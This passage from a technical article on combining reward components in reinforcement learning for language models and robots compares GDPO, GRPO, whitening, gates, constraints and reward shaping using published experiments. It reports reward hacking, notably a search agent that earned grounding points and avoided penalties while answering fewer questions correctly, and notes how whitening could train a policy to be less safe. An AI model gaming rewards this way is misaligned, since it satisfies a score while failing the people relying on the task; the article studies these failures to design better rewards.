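| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals, though the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more between runs. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, which reached 40.9% accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format in 82.2% of responses with GDPO and 81.6% with GRPO.

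When the researchers left out the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. They attribute this to unstable training, but the components' different scales may also have contributed. If the responses to a question differ only in format, their raw totals differ by at most 1, while differences in correctness can reach 6. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the smaller differences, and without it, such questions have little effect on the update. But this would not explain why the share of correctly formatted responses fell below the untrained model's.

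The researchers also trained three models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across the three models and five test sets, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. It produced fewer responses over the limit in all 15. But on problems from the AIME competition, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO. In the smallest model's training curves, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods while correctness at first declined, so separate normalisation did not stop the model from learning the easier goal first.

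### Tests by other researchers

Researchers have since tested separate normalisation on different kinds of task. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and can fill in several tokens at once. Filling in more tokens per pass makes the model faster but often less accurate. One reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The other was the average number of tokens produced per pass. With separate normalisation, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 90.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K at 5.58 tokens per pass. Without it, the model solved 85.3% at 4.96 tokens per pass. Before this training, the model had solved 88.9% at 2.85 tokens per pass, so adding the raw rewards made it faster but less accurate.

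These figures come from the checkpoint in each run with the best combined score for speed and accuracy, and the comparison covers a single test set. Another part of the method, which directly raises the probability of the correct responses found during training, mattered more for accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell to 80.7%.

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO with four reward components to train a model that writes presentation slides. A program measures each slide's aspect ratio, empty space, collisions between elements and layout imbalance. The researchers trained the model with and without normalising each component separately, and people with experience in slide design rated the results.

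| Measure | Before training | Raw rewards added first | Each normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct aspect ratio | 36% | 75% | 85% |
| Empty space (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| Imbalance (lower is better) | 1.545 | 1.071 | 1.111 |
| Human rating | 3.314 | 3.435 | 3.561 |

Separate normalisation improved the aspect ratio and reduced collisions, while the other two measures became slightly worse. The raters preferred the result overall and reported that a distorted aspect ratio affected their judgement most.

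Both versions already used components between 0 and 1. For empty space, collisions and imbalance, Pan and colleagues give a slide the full score if its measurement is below a lower threshold and zero if it is above an upper one, with a smooth curve in between. When they kept separate normalisation but removed this conversion, the collision score ended at 0.136, worse than before training.

Extreme values are a likely reason. If four slides have raw collision scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, the last one inflates the standard deviation so much that the normalised scores of the first three differ by at most 0.08. Capping the raw scores at 1 raises that gap to 0.44, so the model can learn from the smaller improvements. Dividing by the standard deviation standardises a component's overall spread, but the designer still has to decide how the raw scores should be distributed within it, for example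 by capping them.

Olaleye and colleagues found results less favourable to GDPO. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Liu and colleagues on tool calling, with accuracy and format as the first two components. They then added a length score and, in a further setting, a score for the structure of the tool call. The training reward in the table is the weighted total, averaged over 500 training steps. Accuracy is the final model's average score, including partial credit, on 500 unseen prompts.

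| Components | Training reward, GRPO | Training reward, GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts, GRPO | Accuracy on new prompts, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 0.519 | 0.516 |

GDPO earned a higher training reward than GRPO with both three and four components, but it did better on new prompts only with three. In that three-component test, GRPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.076 across seven runs, compared with 0.012 for GDPO, so GRPO was unreliable as well as worse on average. The accuracy figures for four components come from only two runs per method. These experiments are good evidence that separate normalisation helps a policy raise several rewards at once, but weaker evidence that it also improves results on new problems.

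A common scale also cannot correct a flaw in what the components measure. In Joarder and colleagues' experiments, training with separately normalised rewards still broke down at around step 240. Both rewards, self-certainty and agreement, came from the model itself. Training on self-certainty alone led to short, formulaic responses of about 100 tokens, while training on agreement alone made responses longer and less consistent. Training remained stable until step 340 only after the researchers added a penalty that restrained the small share of tokens most responsible for the loss of variety.

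### When a component barely varies

Dividing by a small standard deviation turns small differences into large ones. Olaleye and colleagues give the length score in their tool-calling experiment as an example. Responses that earned no credit for accuracy scored zero on length, while the others scored only between 0.61 and about 0.76. Suppose that four of these other responses score 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.69. The difference of 0.01 is equivalent to about nine words in a 60-word response. After normalisation, the last response scores about +1.5 on length, as much as a correct answer earns on correctness when the other three are wrong. Giving length a low weight reduces this effect but does not remove it.

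GRPO can also magnify a trivial difference, but only when the responses tie on everything else. If they also differ in accuracy, a 0.01 difference in the length score hardly changes the total. GDPO scales the length scores to a standard deviation of one in both cases, so a component goes from no influence to full influence as soon as its scores differ slightly. The problem is much milder for scores of 0 or 1, because the standard deviation in a group of four is then either zero or at least 0.50.

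One solution is to divide by the component's standard deviation over the whole batch, which is normally much larger than its spread among nearly identical responses. But the method that Olaleye and colleagues tested also subtracts the batch average instead of the group average, so responses tend to receive positive advantages just because their prompts are easy. In their two-component setting, normalising over the batch gave a training reward of 0.965, compared with 0.986 for GDPO on the same three random seeds.

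*LightningRL* describes another solution, which is to discard any prompt whose responses hardly differ in speed. The method also discards prompts on which every response is wrong, because speed alone would determine the update and training would reinforce fast wrong answers. Without these two filters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 87.2%. The experiment removed them together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from magnified differences in speed.

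### Overlapping components and whitening

Normalising each component separately gives them all the same spread but does not remove any correlation between them. Correlated components still raise each other's covariance with the sum, which, as Olaleye and colleagues point out, changes what the weights do. Suppose two normalised components have weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The first has a covariance of 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 with the sum and the second has 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3, so the covariances are nearly equal even though one weight is twice the other. This is a problem only if the designer meant the weights to apply to what is distinctive in each component.

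The method that Olaleye and colleagues propose, WAS-PO (Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization), is for designers who did mean that. It normalises each component over the batch, transforms the normalised scores so that they are no longer correlated, and only then applies the weights. Statisticians call such a transformation whitening. Many transformations would remove the correlation, and WAS-PO uses the one that keeps each new score as close as possible to its original component. For two components with correlation ρ, the new scores are

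u₁ = pz₁ − qz₂

u₂ = pz₂ − qz₁

where p = ½(1/√(1 − ρ) + 1/√(1 + ρ)) and q = ½(1/√(1 − ρ) − 1/√(1 + ρ)). With a correlation of 0.6, p is 1.19 and q is 0.40. Each new score therefore subtracts some of the other component, which removes the variation they share.

This subtraction can reverse a component. In the weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, the original score z₂ has a net weight of pw₂ − qw₁. If w₂ is the smaller weight, the net weight is negative whenever

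ρ > 2w₁w₂ / (w₁² + w₂²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the lighter component's net weight turns negative when the correlation between the components exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.6, it is −0.04. At 0.98, it is −2.01, and the heavier component's net weight is +2.94. When the lighter component's net weight is negative, training rewards the policy for doing worse on that component whenever this doesn't reduce its score on the heavier one. If the two weights are equal, neither net weight turns negative at any correlation.

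Olaleye and colleagues observed such a reversal on GSM8K. They gave a correct answer a weight of 1 and the requested answer format a weight of 0.3, and gave the format reward only for correct answers. Early in training the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. With GDPO both rewards rose to 0.86. The program that checked answers also accepted the last number in a response, so the policy could stop using the format without losing accuracy. The correlation fell as the format disappeared, but WAS-PO estimated it with a moving average that updated slowly, so the estimate was still above the limit at step 50, when the format reward had already dropped to 0.28.

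In the tool-calling experiment, WAS-PO earned a higher training reward than GDPO in every run with three or four components, by an average of 3.8% with three and 3.9% with four. Its accuracy on new prompts was lower than GDPO's. With three components it was 0.438 against 0.446, a difference that could be due to chance, and with four it was 0.486 against 0.516. With two components, WAS-PO trailed GDPO on both training reward and accuracy. The gains in training reward may not come from whitening, because WAS-PO also normalises over the batch instead of the group, and the researchers separated the two changes only with two components.

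Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts. They advise designers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or at least not to whiten them. They also warn against whitening a safety reward if its net weight could become negative. If the safety reward overlaps strongly with a more heavily weighted reward, such as one for helpfulness, whitening could train the policy to be less safe even though both rewards measure what they should.

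## Setting priorities with weights, conditions and constraints

Putting components on a common scale makes their weights easier to compare, but the weights still only set how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. A higher weight on correctness doesn't mean that the policy will learn correctness first. A designer who needs a firmer priority can make the reward for one component conditional on another, or set a minimum level for a component and have the training algorithm adjust the weight to reach it.

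### Learning goes first to what is easy

The covariance formula of Motwani and colleagues shows why an easy component can improve faster than a hard one. If a component is independent of the others, its average score improves at a rate proportional to its weight times its variance. For a component scored 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that earn the point. If a policy keeps half its responses within a length limit and solves 5% of the problems, the variance is 0.25 for length and 0.0475 for correctness. With equal weights, the length score then improves about five times as fast as the correctness score.

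Brevity may have a second advantage that the formula leaves out, because a habit of writing less carries over across prompts, while learning to solve one problem often helps little with another.

Economists have a similar account of how employees respond to pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra effort. If the tasks compete for the same hours, higher pay for one draws effort away from the rest. A difficult task with a high rate of pay can attract less effort than an easy task with a low rate, because an hour spent on the easy task may earn more. The model implies that when an important task is hard to measure, the employer may do better to weaken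 the incentives on the other tasks, or even to pay a fixed wage. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get less of the teaching that tests don't measure.

Training has a limited number of updates, and each one follows the steepest available gain in total reward, so the economic model may apply even though a policy doesn't decide how to spend its effort. Applying the model would mean lowering the weight on the easy component, perhaps by a large factor.

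Liu and colleagues tested this by training DeepSeek-R1-7B with the mathematics rewards described earlier, which gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Before training, 85.6% of the model's responses to AIME problems were over the limit. Training removed nearly all of these long responses even at a length weight of 0.25, and halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the result. With GDPO, the share over the limit was 0.2% at a length weight of 1, 0.8% at 0.5 and 3.9% at 0.25. With GRPO, the shares were 2.1%, 2.3% and 4.9%.

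Accuracy changed a little more. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose by about one percentage point with each cut in the length weight, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but stayed below the untrained model's 55.4%. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one point is less than a third of a problem.

The weight mattered so little partly because responses rank in the same order at 0.25 and 0.75. With a length weight w between 0 and 1, a short correct answer scores 1 + w, a long correct answer 1, a short wrong answer w and a long wrong answer 0. At any positive weight, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long wrong one. On problems that the policy rarely solves, most comparisons are between wrong answers, so training favours giving up early.

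In GRPO, the length weight w has no effect on a group whose answers are all wrong, because each total reward is w times the length score and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w. GDPO does not cancel w within each group, yet its response lengths were almost as insensitive to it, so the cancellation can only partly explain GRPO's insensitivity.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

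A gate removes the payment for short wrong answers. If r₁ is the main component, r₂ the secondary one and t a threshold, the gated version of r₂ is

r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same four weights but gave the length point only to correct answers. A long correct answer still scores 1 and a short one 1 + w, but every wrong answer now scores 0. The table shows the AIME results with GDPO.

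| Length weight | Accuracy, no gate | Over the limit, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Over the limit, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At equal weights, the gate raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Averaged over all five test sets, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and the share over the limit rose from 0.2% to 4.9%. The gate did not change accuracy on MATH, an easier set where the model already solved about 94% of the problems.

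GRPO gained less from the gate. Its AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% at equal weights, but 29.2% of responses exceeded the limit, and its average accuracy over the five sets stayed at 68.3%.

Liu and colleagues also report that the length weight worked more predictably once the gate was in place. This is true of GRPO, where each cut in the weight raised the share of long AIME responses, from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and then 51.2%. Under GDPO, the share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first cut and then hardly changed. They published only one figure per setting, so the jump could be a real effect or an unusual run.

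### Both remedies on the four responses

In the running example, response A is correct but long and badly laid out, and response C is wrong but short and tidy. The table shows the GRPO advantages under the plain sum, a sum that gives correctness a weight of 3, and a gate that counts format and length only for correct answers.

| Response | Plain sum | Correctness weight of 3 | Gate on correctness |
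|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | +1.31 | +1.50 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| C | +1.50 | +0.26 | −0.50 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.78 | −0.50 |

Tripling the correctness weight gives A the highest total, but the update still makes C more likely. C's total of 2 is above the group's mean of 1.75 because B and D are also wrong and pass only one check each. C's advantage would be negative only if the correctness weight exceeded 4.

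The required weight grows as correct answers become rarer. If a share p of the group is correct and half the group passes each of the other two checks, the mean total is 1 + wp, where w is now the weight on correctness. A wrong answer that passes both checks scores 2, so training reinforces it unless w is greater than 1/p. With one correct answer in a group of 16, the weight must exceed 16, and if none are correct, no weight is large enough.

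Researchers sometimes weight the main goal heavily enough that a response that fails it can't outscore one that meets it, as in the work on faithful uncertainty described earlier. A weight of 3 is enough here, because format and length together are worth only 2. A then scores higher than C, but training can still reinforce C relative to B and D.

With the gate, C scores no higher than any other wrong answer, but correct answers can still receive different rewards. If the group included a fifth response that was correct, tidy and short, its advantage would be +1.69 and A's would be +0.15, compared with −0.67 for A under the plain sum.

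The drawback is that a group without a correct answer has four totals of zero and produces no update. Such groups are common on hard problems. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal and draws other prompts to replace them. This avoids wasting part of the batch, but the policy learns nothing from the discarded prompts, which are often the hardest.

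### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

A gate can also be gradual. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how a reward with five independent parts went wrong and how a gradual gate replaced it. The reward was for a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its main component was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. A second component rewarded grounding, measured by comparing the words of the answer with the retrieved passages. The other three penalized the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Because the reward was a weighted sum, the agent could earn the grounding points and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

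At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score was about 88%, but it answered only 19.9% of the held-out questions correctly. At step 1,302, training broke down, with responses growing until they reached the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the form of the reward was at fault, and that different weights would only have changed which easy points the agent collected.

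The replacement reward was

F1 + g(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

where g(F1) = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1)). The factor g is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. An answer that is nearly right therefore earns a little for good search behaviour, which a strict gate would withhold. This works only if F1 is above zero on a reasonable share of attempts. For harder tasks, Verma recommends first training on worked examples, giving more partial credit or starting with easier questions.

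Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but the handbook's comparisons show that the missing gate cannot have been the only cause of the first breakdown. In a later run with the ungated sum, training did not collapse, although the results were worse than with the gate. A run with F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, with the agent making large numbers of needless searches, so the additional components seem to have helped keep training stable. The fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is also uncertain if it comes from the project's early evaluations, which used about 36 questions per dataset, a number Verma later judged too small for choosing between versions of the agent.

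The new formula also gates the penalties, so when F1 is zero, the agent loses nothing by making twenty searches instead of two. This may be acceptable for wasted searches, but a penalty for harmful content should stay outside the gate, because a response can do harm whether or not it is correct.

### What no set of weights can select

However easy the components are, some balanced responses can't get the highest total under any choice of weights. Suppose three possible responses to a prompt score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two components. With a weight of w on the first component and 1 − w on the second, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third response never has the highest total, even though neither of the others is better than it on both components. If it had scored 0.6 on each, it would have had the highest total for any w between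 0.4 and 0.6.

A policy that gives the first response half the time and the second response the other half averages 0.5 on each component, which beats 0.4. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one component's average without lowering another's. If policies can choose their responses at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the components for some set of positive weights, but weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies when a policy must always give the same response to a prompt.

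*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed reward weights miss good compromises in practice, even though language models sample at random, because the relation between a model's parameters and its average scores is highly non-linear. Its method changes the reward weights during training. This argument is compatible with the theorem, which covers every conceivable random policy, because training can reach only the policies that the network can represent and that small updates lead to.

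Even where the theorem applies, weights give poor control over the mixture. In the example, all mixtures of the first two responses have the same total under equal weights, so training does not favour an even split. Under any other weights, the best policy gives only one of the two responses. Qiu and colleagues instead recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall. The shortfall on a component is the gap between the best achievable average and the policy's average. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1 for a policy that always gives the first response or always the second, 0.6 for one that always gives the balanced response, and 0.5 for the even mixture. The method therefore selects the even mixture if the policy can mix responses, and the balanced response if it cannot.

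Whether a good average is enough depends on who bears the failures. Computation adds up over many responses, so a response that uses little can offset one that uses a lot. A patient who asks for medical advice, however, usually reads one answer. If half the answers are accurate but incomprehensible and the other half are clear but wrong, accuracy and clarity both average 0.5, yet nobody receives usable advice. The reward must then combine the scores within each response by a non-linear rule. Using the lowest score, for example, gives 0.4 to a response that scores 0.4 on both accuracy and clarity, and 0 to the other two kinds. Rubric criteria that must hold jointly need the same kind of rule.

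### Thresholds and learned multipliers

Designers often find it easier to name an acceptable level than a weight. They may want the most helpful model whose responses break a safety rule at most 1% of the time, without knowing what penalty would achieve this. Constrained optimisation takes the level as its input:

maximise E[r₀] subject to E[c₁] ≤ d₁, …, E[c_K] ≤ d_K

Here r₀ is the main reward, c₁ to c_K are costs, d₁ to d_K are the highest acceptable averages, and E is the average over the policy's responses. The usual method trains the policy on the combined reward

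r₀ − λ₁c₁ − … − λ_K c_K

The multipliers λ₁ to λ_K act as weights, but training adjusts them. After each batch, the program updates each one by the rule

new λₖ = max(0, λₖ + α(average cₖ − dₖ))

where α is a step size. A multiplier rises while its cost is above the threshold and falls once the cost is below it.

In the running example, a designer could maximise format and length on the condition that at least half the answers are correct. Only a quarter are, which is 0.25 short of the condition. With a step size of 4, far larger than a real system would use, the multiplier on correctness rises by 1 at each update. If it starts at 1 and the responses don't change, it reaches 3 after two updates, which gives the same advantages as the fixed weight of 3. After four updates it reaches 5, and C's advantage turns negative.

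At any moment a multiplier is only a weight, so it cannot create a correctness signal in a group where every answer is wrong. If the threshold is unattainable, the multiplier keeps rising until the main reward has almost no influence.

Two papers from 2023 applied constraints to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on rewards derived from people's judgements of its responses. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues set a threshold for each component of a composite reward so that training would not push any of them too far. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold.

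Later papers address weaknesses in both methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that Moskovitz and colleagues' multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met the constraints, because the function that kept them between −1 and 1 also made them slow to change. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that Safe RLHF is more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF because it changes the policy and the multiplier at the same time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the threshold.

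A limit on average harm also allows a few very harmful responses if enough others are harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that go beyond such a limit. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

The designer still has to choose the threshold, and some thresholds are easier to interpret than others. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets its threshold at 1.495 on a learned harm score, after finding that a looser one made the model more helpful but also more harmful. A threshold on how often something happens is easier to interpret. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within different spending budgets and limits the share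 of attempts that overspend. Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises only if the agent overspends too often at that budget.

### Constraints compared with weights and gates

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted learned multipliers to GRPO. Their costs are also yes-or-no measures, so a threshold of 0.01 means that at most 1% of attempts may break the rule. They found that adding the rewards and costs before normalising them interferes with the multipliers. GRPO divides the total by a standard deviation that depends on every multiplier, so changing one multiplier also changes the influence of all the other components. Normalising each component first, as GDPO does, removes this interference.

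They tested the difference in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running low on battery in at most 1% of cases. When they added the raw scores before normalising them, the agent almost never broke either rule, even though the learned multipliers were small. When they normalised each score separately, violations rose towards the permitted 1%, and the results varied less across five runs. The first agent was more cautious than the designers had specified because of how the scores happened to be scaled.

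Girgis and colleagues compared constraints with fixed weights and gates in a driving experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, and scored it from 0 to 1 on difficult test scenes. The score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. Otherwise it is an average of measures such as progress and comfort. One version of the training used this score as its reward, which amounts to a gate on all the other measures. Others used fixed weights, either equal or tuned to the model's initial weaknesses. The constrained version maximised progress, comfort and similar measures, with limits of 1% each on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The weighted and constrained versions in the table normalised each component separately.

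| Training method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes | Progress, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Gate on the whole reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

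Only the constrained version improved on the starting model. With equal weights, the car made more progress, which was the easier goal, but left the drivable area more often. With constraints, it made less progress but broke the rules less. Constraints also helped with PPO, the older algorithm, raising the score on real scenes from 0.589 with the gated reward to 0.737. However, training towards a threshold does not guarantee that the model will meet it in new situations. The constrained GRPO model had a target of staying in the drivable area in 99% of scenes, but did so in only 92.8% of the real test scenes.

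The gate worked badly here but well in the mathematics experiment, likely because it covered more of the reward here. Liu and colleagues gated only the length point, so a correct answer earned the point for correctness whatever its length. In the driving reward, one violation cancelled everything, including the credit for obeying the other rules. A path with one violation therefore scored the same as a path with three, so the reward did not steer the model toward the better one.

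Girgis and colleagues also trained models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They made short answers the main reward and set thresholds for correctness, format and whole-number answers. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.7% accuracy with an average of 257 tokens, compared with 76.8% and 127 tokens for GDPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 71.2% against 62.9%, with responses of almost the same length. The comparison doesn't include GDPO with a gate on the length reward, so it doesn't show whether a learned multiplier would beat this simpler fix.

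### Choosing a method

The table shows which kind of priority each method can express. Designers can also combine methods. For example, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives fixed weights to objectives that may be traded against each other and learned multipliers to objectives that must meet a required level.

| What the designer wants | Method | Main risk |
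|---|---|---|
| Gains on one component may make up for losses on another | Fixed weights on a common scale | Training improves the easier component first |
| A secondary component matters only if the main goal succeeds, and the policy sometimes succeeds | Gate on the secondary component | Groups with no success produce no update |
| The same, but the policy rarely succeeds fully | Gradual gate based on partial credit, or worked examples first | The policy may learn to collect partial credit |
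| A component must reach a known average level | Constraint with a learned multiplier | The level may be unattainable, and a good average can hide bad responses |
| Every response must be acceptable on every component | Lowest score, or another non-linear rule applied to each response | Improvements on the stronger components earn nothing |
| Harmful behaviour must always cost something | Penalty outside any gate, with its own weight or threshold | A heavy penalty may teach the policy to avoid the task |

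## Placing rewards on the steps that earn them

Weights, gates and constraints control how much each component adds to the total, but GRPO still applies that total to every token in a response. A designer can also choose which parts of the task or response receive each reward. In a task with many steps, such as assembling an object, the reward can arrive after each step instead of only at the end. In a written answer, each component's advantage can be applied mainly to the words that earned it.

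### When a bonus for progress changes the task

Suppose a robot starts five moves from a goal and receives 10 points for reaching it, which ends the attempt. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 point for every move that brings the robot closer and subtracts nothing for a move away. The direct route earns 5 + 10 = 15 points. A robot that repeatedly steps forward and back earns a point every two moves, so after 31 moves it has 16 points and can keep collecting more. Without a time limit, the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

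The problem remains under discounting, a common practice in reinforcement learning that multiplies a reward that comes t moves later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth 50.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the direct route.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace several well-known failures of progress bonuses to the form of the bonus and describe a form that avoids them. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the task. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

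F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises from −5 at the start to 0 at the goal. If γ is 1, a move closer earns 1 point and a move away costs 1 point. The payments around any loop cancel, because the robot ends with the same potential that it started with:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

With γ = 0.99, the cancellation is no longer exact. The first step forward earns 1.04 points and the step back loses 0.95. But the discounted extra reward over a path of T moves always adds up to γᵀ times the final potential, minus the initial potential. The direct route earns 0 − (−5) = 5 extra points. Stepping back and forth for ever also earns 5, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. Since the extra reward is now the same for both, the 10 points for reaching the goal determine which earns more.

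### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues prove that adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any choice of Φ. Their proof covers Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the next state depends only on the current state and action. If Q(s, a) is the most discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, then the new reward changes it to

Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

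The subtracted term is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that a bonus for moving between states may make a worse policy optimal if it does not have this form. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about that task to show it.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, proves that for several algorithms the extra reward produces the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of Q. The potential is then an initial guess about how promising each state is, which saves time if it is good but has to be unlearned if it is bad. Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward, because the same policies remain optimal.

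If a time limit ends an attempt before the robot reaches the goal, the final potential remains in the sum and acts as a bonus for stopping nearby. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, including failed ones. In the example, a robot that stops at distance 5 has a potential of −5, so setting it to zero adds 5 and gives the robot the same sum as one that reaches the goal.

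In GRPO, all responses to a prompt start from the same state, so with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, they receive the same total extra reward. This leaves their advantages unchanged. The extra reward can affect learning only if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it, as the stepwise version in *DeepSeekMath* does.

The designer of a composite reward can give each component its own potential. A weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential, so the guarantee holds for any fixed weights. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) consider the related case where the components are kept as a vector instead of summed.

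### A robot that needed two kinds of progress reward

In *FlowDPG*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested progress rewards on a pair of robot arms that assembled AirPods wireless earphones. The robot had to grasp the charging case, open it, grasp and insert the right earphone, do the same with the left, close the case and put it down. It had to complete these eight stages in sequence without a person resetting anything.

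The reward for each short sequence of movements had three parts:

progress after − progress before + stage bonus + final reward

A separate model used the camera images to estimate the current stage and the progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot earned the stage bonus whenever the estimated stage advanced, and the final reward depended on whether the whole attempt succeeded. A network called a critic learned to predict future reward from each state and action, and training adjusted the robot's actions to increase this prediction.

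Shi and colleagues trained versions without one or both of the progress rewards. The table gives the share of attempts that completed every stage up to each point.

| Reward | Opened the case | Inserted both earphones | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Without progress | 96% | 84% | 80% |
| Without stage bonus | 96% | 80% | 76% |
| Final reward only | 80% | 64% | 60% |

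Removing the progress term lowered the robot's completion rate by 12 percentage points, removing the stage bonus lowered it by 16, and removing both lowered it by 32. Each term supplied some guidance that the other did not, since keeping one did not make up for removing the other. With the final reward alone, the robot completed fewer attempts than one that only imitated human demonstrations, which completed 64%.

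With the worst version, the robot often skipped the earphones and put the closed case straight down. A gripper holding a closed case looks much the same before the robot opens the case as after it has filled and closed it, and the final reward alone did not distinguish the two situations. Shi and colleagues also explain the other versions' failures. Without the progress term, the critic had little basis for ranking movements within a stage, and removing the stage bonus left it little basis for ranking finishing a stage above hovering near the end of it.

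The evidence for these last two explanations is weaker than the evidence that both terms help. The percentages are consistent with 25 attempts per version, the number in the main comparison, so 80% and 76% would differ by one attempt. The two versions also had identical completion rates through the first five stages. Seven other reinforcement learning methods used the same full reward and finished between 68% and 80% of attempts, so the reward alone was not enough to produce the 92% result.

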